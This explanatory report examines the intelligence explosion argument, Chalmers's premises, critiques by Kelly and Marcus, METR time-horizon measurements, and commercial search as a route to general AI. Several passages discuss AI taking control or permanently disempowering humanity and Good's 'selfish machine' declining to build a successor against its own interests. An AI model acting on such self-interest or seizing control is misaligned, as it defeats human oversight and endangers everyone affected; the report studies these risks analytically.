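# Superintelligence as an existential risk: the intelligence explosion argument and whether advanced machine intelligence is inevitable

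## The argument, its origins and its terms

The intelligence explosion argument concerns what happens once machines can design machines. Its defenders hold that continued research in artificial intelligence (AI) will produce systems as capable as people and then more capable ones, and that such systems will design better successors at a growing pace. Many of them add that this could kill humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. The statistician I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of the argument in a paper that scholars date to either 1965 or 1966.

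Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The definition makes the machine a better engineer than any person, but it leaves open how anyone would build the first one and how much better each new machine would be than the last. Good also moved quickly from what the machine could do to what would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes that the machine would use its ability. Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, though people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself, for instance by growing larger.

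The passage ends with a sentence that most readers know in a shortened form: the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stops there when he quotes it in *The Singularity*. Good added a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article on Gizmodo, people who quote the passage nearly always omit this clause, along with the paper's opening line, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thus thought that humanity needed the machine but that it might not obey. His condition is peculiar because it relies on the machine itself to supply the method of control. He did not think an off switch would be an adequate substitute. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject,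 quotes his 1970 explanation that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots.

Muehlhauser's timeline begins before Good, with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race. It also includes a 1949 remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that above a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines could produce offspring more capable than themselves. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In another 1951 warning, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments,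 "we should, as a species, feel greatly ...". Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted that forecast, said he expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and popularised the name "singularity" for the event. According to Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, more formal work began after 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI (it later turned to studying the dangers of such systems instead), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the concern to a wide public in 2014. In 2010, Chalmers complained that the discussion still went on mostly outside universities. By contrast, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include scientists at OpenAI,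 Anthropic and Microsoft, treat an explosion as something that could begin within a few years in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Terms

In this report, human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system could take over from an accountant, a patent lawyer and people in most other professions without a noticeable drop in quality. Beating every chess master would not be enough to qualify. Chalmers uses a lower standard, the intelligence of an average human, so comparing forecasts requires checking which standard each forecaster used.

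Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. Burden quotes Bostrom's wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". For example, leading mathematicians, drug designers and diplomats might all consult such a system as a child consults an adult. How large the gap must be is a matter of choice, and Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

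Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. For example, a model might rewrite the software that trains its successor so that the successor learns more from the same chips. The successor might then find a further improvement that the older model missed. The term applies even if no single machine rewrites itself and people stay involved at every step.

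Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, but by 2026 could complete tasks that take hours to days. A comparable jump over a single summer would be an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee one. Better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips, but that loop has not compressed years of progress into months.

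Older definitions of an intelligence explosion include the level of intelligence reached as well as the pace. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. If the term is defined by pace alone, an explosion might stop well short of superintelligence.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a world in which people lived in some comfort but machines made every important decision and nobody could ever change that. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

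### Five claims

With these terms the whole argument comes to five claims:

1. AI research continues.
2. Continued research produces human-level AI.
3. AI goes on to exceed the best human performance.
4. AI systems then speed up their own improvement enough to cause an intelligence explosion.
5. The systems that result expose humanity to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others, though people tend to accept or reject them all together. For example, superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence, on some agreed measure, doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350. In both cases machines would end up far more intelligent than people, but without making years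 of progress in months. Thorstad himself treats the claims separately, granting for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence and directing his criticism at the growth that is supposed to follow.

An explosion could also happen without superintelligence. Chalmers considers the possibility that one skill, such as programming, amplifies itself from generation to generation while other abilities, such as solving social problems or waging war, don't improve with it. He adds that the loop could in principle start below human level, with a system that is mediocre overall but good at improving systems. The acceleration would then come before the machines surpassed people, and the order of the list would be wrong.

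An intelligence explosion could end well or badly. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. Someone who accepts the argument about accelerating progress therefore still needs a separate argument about what the machines would do, or what people would do with them.

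The danger does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. Machines that overtook people gradually over forty years might still end up with aims that conflict with human survival. Chan and colleagues argue that a fast transition would leave less time to notice problems, coordinate a slowdown, or build defences such as vaccines, which have to be manufactured and distributed. A reader who gives each of the five claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, arrives at about 33 percent for the full chain. That is a fair estimate for the full chain, but it is too low as an estimate of the danger because it leaves out every route to disaster without an explosion.

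### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated Good's passage as three premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He writes "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he regards both estimates as cautious. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

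The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. Let δ be the ratio between the intelligence of the first AI+ and that of its creator. Chalmers assumes a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that holds, every generation can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and after *n* generations the machines are at least δⁿ times as intelligent as the original creator. Reaching a hundred times human intelligence takes log(100)/log(δ) generations, rounded up, which is 7 if each machine is twice as intelligent as its maker and 49 if each is 10 percent more intelligent.

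The argument depends on the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers acknowledges. He gives the example of a 10 percent gain that makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the machines would end up only about 21 percent above where they began, far short of superintelligence. He thinks diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that returns will diminish so sharply, because among humans small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. He notes that Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's lead to nothing of comparable importance, but one historical comparison is weak evidence for a premise that has to hold over dozens of generations.

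The induction also gives no dates. Forty-nine generations at two years each would take 98 years. A rapid explosion requires the machines to get faster as well as cleverer, which Chalmers treats as a logically independent idea, the "speed explosion". If each generation needs two years of its own working time and runs twice as fast as the one before, the successive steps take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total approaches four years but never exceeds it. Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics prevent this from continuing for ever, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit.

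The proviso concerns defeaters, which in Chalmers's sense are anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Some are motivational, such as people losing interest in building AI+ or governments preventing it by legal, financial or military means. Others are situational, such as a nuclear war that destroys the chip factories or a shortage of energy. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they mean the systems never had the capacity to build something much better. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be trivial, since it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. An AI+ might also be unwilling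 to create a successor because, like Good's selfish machine, it concludes that doing so is against its interests.

### Two senses of "inevitable"

In a reply to Chalmers, Prinz (2013) observed that on this argument superintelligence is "likely, but not quite inevitable", since a disaster or a lack of motivation could still prevent it. The word "inevitable" covers two claims. The conditional claim, a version of which Chalmers defends, is that people will build superintelligence if AI research continues. The unconditional claim is that people will build it because nobody will or can stop the research. Vinge asserted the unconditional claim when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His "if" refers only to technical possibility, not to human decisions.

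A person can accept the conditional claim, that continued research would produce superintelligence, and still reject the unconditional claim that superintelligence is inevitable. People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence normally hold this position, because they think it could be built but also that it could be prevented. An engineer who expects present methods to stall may instead think that no government will ever halt AI research, but that the research will not produce superintelligence anyway. Facts about brains, algorithms and chips are evidence about whether continued research would succeed. Whether the research will continue depends on what companies and governments want and on how well they can enforce an agreement, which measuring a machine's abilities cannot settle.

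## Why continued research is expected to reach and pass human-level intelligence

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris has argued in nontechnical terms that superintelligence would follow if research continued. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he wrote that people need only keep producing better computers, and that they will do so unless they destroy themselves or meet their end some other way. In a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he set out three assumptions and asked anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming to find a fault in one of them. He assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence.

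### What Harris's assumptions establish

Harris's evidence that matter can be intelligent is the human brain, which he describes as "1,200 cc of salty porridge". A brain is made of atoms, and it can learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar settings. This is good evidence that a physical system can have general intelligence, but weaker evidence that a digital computer can, since a brain is living tissue that develops inside a body over many years. Harris writes only that there is no reason to believe a suitably advanced computer couldn't do the same, which puts the burden of proof on doubters but doesn't show that they are wrong.

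He expects people to keep improving their machines because intelligence is so valuable. People want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, for example, and companies want the profits. He asks his audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, progress in computing stops, and he thinks only something on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could stop it permanently. Behind the other, the machines get better every year until they surpass their makers. The two doors leave out at least two possibilities, that governments might prohibit the research or that it might continue but achieve less and less.

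Machines could keep improving forever without reaching human-level intelligence if each gain were half the size of the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. Harris says that the pace of progress is irrelevant because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". His conclusion requires a stronger assumption than the one he states: the improvements must not shrink so quickly that their total falls short of human level.

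Harris argues that people are far from the peak of intelligence. He imagines a spectrum with a chicken near one end, most people further along, and the mathematician John von Neumann further still, and he thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the spectrum extends well beyond von Neumann. The picture is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how far the spectrum extends or how hard it would be to move along it.

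This argument is compatible with superintelligence arriving in five years or in five hundred, and Harris regards the date as beside the point. When AI researchers offer the reassurance that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, he replies that nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build it safely. That is a fair reply to someone who uses a distant date as a reason to do nothing, but the date still matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do first.

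### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers offers two arguments that give some reason to think computers can match the intelligence of brains. One concerns brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. He also argues that people will be able to emulate this machine within centuries, and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI.

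Several philosophers and scientists reject one of these steps. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. Penrose, for instance, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. This seems the right choice for questions about what machines will do to the world, because an unconscious system that designs better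 weapons than any human engineer is just as important as a conscious one.

The most damaging objection would be that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for a version this strong. He doesn't regard the matter as completely settled.

The premise about timing has the least support. Chalmers bases it on the steady growth of biological knowledge and the claim that physical processes can in principle be simulated as closely as one likes. But such a simulation might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Kelly (2017) makes this objection in the *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, arguing that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has. He concludes that only something very like brain tissue could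 think very like a person at a practical speed and cost. He may be right about faithful copies, but human-level results don't require human-like processes. Kelly's own example of flight illustrates this, since aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Someone might reply that evolution needed a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. The reply about luck is hard to test because even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone discussing the question would live on such a planet. We therefore can't infer much about how easy it was from the fact that it happened here. The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how much time foresight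 would save, and evolution had billions of years.

Chalmers concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by the time he wrote. Pioneers of one method after another made optimistic predictions that failed, though many had not been obviously unreasonable. He concluded that the main obstacle was finding the right software, which faster chips alone would not provide. The two arguments give good reason to think that human-level AI is possible, but hardly any reason to expect it in 2030 rather than 2200.

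### Why human level need not be a ceiling

In the 2015 essay, Harris calls "human level" a false goal. An ordinary laptop already has a superhuman memory and calculates faster than any person. If engineers added general intelligence to such a machine, he argues, it would exceed human performance at every task that involves intelligence, unless they deliberately weakened it or copied a brain along with its limitations. "Every task" is too strong, since a machine with perfect recall might still have worse judgment than a good judge. But the underlying point is sound, because machines' abilities don't all improve at the same rate. By the time the weakest reaches human level, many of the others will be far above it.

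Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from the way engineers work. He calls a method of making intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data or experience, seems extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent would have to hold that humans are at a maximum of possible intelligence, or that human engineers can create their equals but nothing smarter. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and either would be a remarkable coincidence.

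Narrow tasks provide some direct evidence that machines can surpass human skill. AlphaGo Zero, a system that the company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned without any records of human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that it played itself millions of times and within days could defeat earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players. It could learn from its own games because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but most intellectual work has neither.

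Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a machine could far surpass people in general, which an online reading group's guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no faster than they are.

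Harris imagines a machine no more intelligent than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but a million times faster because electronic circuits are about a million times faster than biochemical ones. In a week it would do roughly 20,000 years of work. This assumes that thinking speeds up in proportion to circuit speed. If the machine needs a million times as many steps as a brain to reach the same conclusion, the advantage disappears. Research also involves more than thinking, and Kelly points out that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so on his definitions Harris's machine would be a human-level AI that runs very fast, though the label makes little difference for most practical purposes.

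Collective superintelligence is the easiest form to imagine, because companies and universities already achieve things that no individual could. Training another human chemist takes decades, but copying a trained program requires only the computers to run it. However, a million copies of a mediocre chemist might not equal one great chemist, and this form works best on problems that can be divided into parts.

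Quality superintelligence is harder to describe because, by definition, people have no examples of it. The usual comparison is with other animals. No number of chimpanzees, however long they had, would produce a legal code, because they lack human-like language and long-term planning. In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a participant in the reading group asks whether this form is really distinct. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is just a very fast one. That is correct in principle, but in practice the person would die long before finishing, and copying out the steps would not help them understand the result. Kelly's remark about unlimited time and memory also applies, though here it supports Bostrom.

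### Is intelligence one scale?

*It's not Intelligence* (2016), a Conscious Entities blog post about Harris's talk, responds to the idea of levels of intelligence by asking him "better at what?" Kelly develops this objection at length, arguing that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but this doesn't make it superhuman in general. Kelly expects machines, too, to be superhuman in some respects and poor in others. He also makes an engineering argument that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine built to do everything will be worse at each task than a machine specialised for it.

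The objection weakens some versions of the case. Harris's line from the chicken to von Neumann assumes a single scale, and so does any claim that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person. The objection matters much less for a definition based on performance in particular domains. One can check whether a system proves theorems better than the best mathematicians, drafts contracts better than the best lawyers, and so on, without assigning it a single number. Chalmers shows that even the argument for an explosion doesn't require a general measure. It requires only a self-amplifying skill, such as programming, and a link between that skill and the abilities people care about. Whether the link holds is a separate question for each ability, and Chalmers thinks it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

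Kelly's argument about trade-offs establishes less than he suggests. He observes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. But factories mechanised without such a machine. A collection of specialised AI systems that between them outperformed the best people in nearly every field would have the same consequences as a single system that did.

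Even if intelligence has a finite limit, that limit could still be far above the human level. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit is not the human level, since every other physical quantity is finite. The speed of light is finite, for example, but a car can still be faster than a horse. A data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy from food, as a human brain does. Kelly's own examples of squirrels and calculators show that the human level is not the maximum for several abilities.

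In a 2017 essay, Kelly wrote that he could find no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, only that the money and computing power put into it were. He asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied that exponential effort produces progress one level at a time. Kelly's claim about performance is now out of date, because researchers have since found a measure of output that does grow exponentially, at least for one kind of work.

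### The measured record

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), proposed the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI model completes half the time. METR paid attention to human working time because it gives very different tasks a common unit. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on the same task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

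P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task for a person, h is the 50 percent horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1, its first "reasoning" model (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A few months later, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). The increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of 240, or nearly eight doublings in about three years. The horizon therefore doubled about every four and a half months, compared with every seven months in METR's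 original paper, which covered the whole period since 2019.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks than the original set. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

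The longer tasks were necessary because the old test was close to saturation, the point at which the best systems solve nearly everything on it. To locate a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could say only that its horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A high score on a saturated test is evidence that a system has at least the ability the test requires, but not of how far it exceeds that level. Some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may therefore have been an artefact of the test.

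### What a 50 percent success rate leaves out

Horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes for 80 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). For Mythos Preview, the 80 percent figure was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

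Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 percent. METR's curve allows a rough estimate. Mythos Preview's horizon drops from 16 hours at 50 percent reliability to 4 hours at 80 percent, which corresponds to k = 1. If the same curve held for easier tasks, the model's horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95 percent and about 10 minutes at 99 percent. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, but it shows that how long a model can work unchecked depends heavily on the reliability required.

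Reliability matters more when failures are hard to detect. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success, and a single undetected failure ruins the whole, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If an automatic check catches every failure and attempts are independent, five attempts at one of these tasks give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. A system can therefore do more than its 50 percent horizon suggests when its work is easy to check, and less when checking is difficult.

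Nearly all of METR's original tasks could be checked by a computer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work, most of which METR's own paper acknowledged. The tasks involve no other people or AI systems to cooperate or compete with, they rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a system that could not do these tasks would have no chance with messier ones. But a horizon of a week in software is no evidence of a horizon of a week in diplomacy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly from one type of task to another.

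The November update also tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff, who scored them, found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to the article, such abilities might lag because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognise success at once, as in mathematics and coding. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

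Data from inside AI companies suggest the same. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he corrects for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times as long. METR's human timings explain part of the gap, because a generally skilled programmer can take up to ten times as long over a task as an expert in that particular code. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. OpenAI's own figures show a more encouraging trend. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of such tasks that OpenAI's systems completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent.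 On those figures, the systems probably succeed half the time on real tasks of close to two hours, a twentieth of a working week.

### Are language models the wrong route?

The systems in METR's series are built around large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some critics doubt that this approach can lead to human-level AI, however far developers extend it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, thinks much of the recent progress came from conventional software attached to the models, such as tools that run code and verify the results. He thinks this supports building hybrid systems, and denies that it shows language models will keep improving with more money and computing power. He also stresses that being good at programming is not the same as general intelligence, and doubts that Mythos Preview was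 an important step towards broad superintelligence.

If Marcus is right, forecasts that extend the present trend deserve less trust, because the supply of easy additions may run out. But the conditional claim concerns AI research as a whole. Chalmers left the route open, naming machine learning, artificial evolution, brain emulation and direct programming as candidates. If one stalls, researchers can move to another, and by Marcus's account they have already started to do so, with good results. To defeat the conditional claim, a critic would have to show that every route fails, which takes an argument about intelligence in general, such as those of Lucas or Penrose. The failure of language models would be a reason to expect human-level AI later, but it would give little reason to expect that it will never come.

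### When

Early forecasts did poorly. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, a prediction he later disowned. Neither happened. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by about 2030 is still open.

Surveys of researchers have given later dates. Thorstad cites two of them. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years. In a survey of frequently cited AI researchers, the median date for the same probability was 2050. In the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, it was 2061. These surveys predate GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. Grace and her colleagues also found that the answers depended partly on how they framed the question.

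At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Naam, its chart projected that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", which would mean the 2030s if "a few" is three or four.

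These forecasts concern different events, so the gap of more than thirty years between them need not be a disagreement. Respondents to the 2022 survey estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, so the machines need capable robots, and "more cheaply" excludes a system that costs more than the workers it could replace. The *AI 2027* chart dates only one ability, completing long software projects, which might arrive while machines remained poor at law or diplomacy. Altman was talking about superintelligence, which requires more intellectual ability than any of the others but doesn't strictly require physical work. A person could consistently expect machines to complete year-long software projects in 2028, match skilled professionals at nearly all intellectual work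 in 2035 and meet the survey's condition in 2060.

Even with one definition, the date depends heavily on which measurement one extends. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, or between five and six doublings. From METR's figure of a week in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to year-long tasks after about 20 months, in mid-2028, and a doubling time of seven months leads to them in early 2030. From the roughly two hours suggested by OpenAI's internal data, reaching a year takes about ten doublings, which at the same two rates gives late 2029 or the second half of 2032. All four dates assume a success rate of only 50 percent.

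The doubling time may shorten or lengthen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because it used AI in its own research. If that continues, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will underestimate progress. Thorstad, however, cites a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population and implied that it would become infinite in 2026. The growth rate fell instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

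## How better search engines and recommendation systems contribute to general AI

Much of the money for AI research comes from companies whose main business is choosing which web pages, videos, posts or advertisements to show people. Some writers think this business could produce general AI without anyone setting out to build it, because a company that makes its search engine slightly better every month, for ordinary commercial reasons, would eventually develop general AI. If they are right, AI research will be very hard to stop, because it is part of the routine work on products that billions of people use.

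### What these systems predict

A search engine estimates how likely each candidate page is to satisfy the person who typed the query, then sorts the pages by that estimate. Engineers have to infer satisfaction from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. *In the Plex*, Levy's book about Google, describes one bad sign, the "short click", where someone follows a link and comes straight back to try again. Rewording the query or going on to the next page of results is another. Google received these signals free of charge from everyone who searched, and came to see them as the basis of a learning mechanism for AI. Peter Norvig, who worked at Google, contrasted this with the method of AI researcher Doug Lenat, who hired and trained people to write knowledge down by hand.

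A recommender system predicts which item a user will choose or like, usually without a query, and ranks items accordingly. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe one that they built at Meta. It does two jobs. Retrieval picks out promising items from a huge catalogue, and ranking estimates what the user would do with each of them. If Φ stands for an item, *a* for an action such as a like or a skip, and *u* for a summary of the user so far, retrieval estimates

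p(Φᵢ₊₁ | uᵢ)

which is the probability of each possible next item. Ranking estimates

p(aᵢ₊₁ | Φ₀, a₀, Φ₁, a₁, …, Φᵢ₊₁)

which is the probability of each action, given everything the user has seen and done and the item now on offer. For example, if someone watched a video about baking bread to the end and skipped a car review, retrieval might propose several hundred cookery videos, and ranking would estimate the chance that this person finishes each one.

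*TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that handles about 20,000 requests a second with roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates each, or between 10 and 24 million scores a second. Users respond only to the few items they see, so the system gets no direct feedback on the rest. A system that predicts clicks well may still serve its users badly if clicks are a poor measure of what is good for them.

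### Why better prediction seems to require understanding

A search engine can handle many queries with simple statistics, by matching the words in the query, counting the links to each page and noting what earlier users clicked. The remaining errors are harder to remove. Someone who types "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa" wants advice for Brazilians visiting the United States, but until 2019 Google's engine tended to overlook the word "to" and return advice for Americans visiting Brazil. A person who asks whether a painkiller is safe with their blood pressure tablets needs an engine that can apply some pharmacology and, ideally, take account of the person's age and other illnesses. In 2014, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then working on language at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company's search technology understood only the lower levels of meaning, such as synonyms.

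According to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*, Google's co-founder Larry Page told an audience at Stanford in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". Computer scientists use this term for problems that would take human-level AI to solve. The transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002) garbles the phrase as "I had it complete" but preserves Page's reasoning that solving search "means you can answer any question, which means you can do basically anything". In Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002), Page said that the mission required Google to understand everything in the world as well as what each user wanted. Fortune (2025) quotes an interview from October 2000 in which he had already called artificial intelligence "the ultimate version of Google".

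Page was probably right about a finished search engine, if "finished" means that it answers every question correctly. But his remark describes the end point and doesn't show that commercial improvement will reach it. Clicks reward only what users can recognise as good. Someone who reads a confident but mistaken page about their medicine may leave satisfied, and the engine will record a success. Clicks are least informative when an answer goes beyond what the user could check, which is where superhuman ability would matter most.

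### Two routes from products to general AI

The claim that better search leads to general AI could mean two things. One is that the product itself becomes generally intelligent by small steps. The other is that the product brings in money and creates demand for methods, data, chips and skilled staff, which people then use to build general AI, even if the search engine itself never becomes intelligent.

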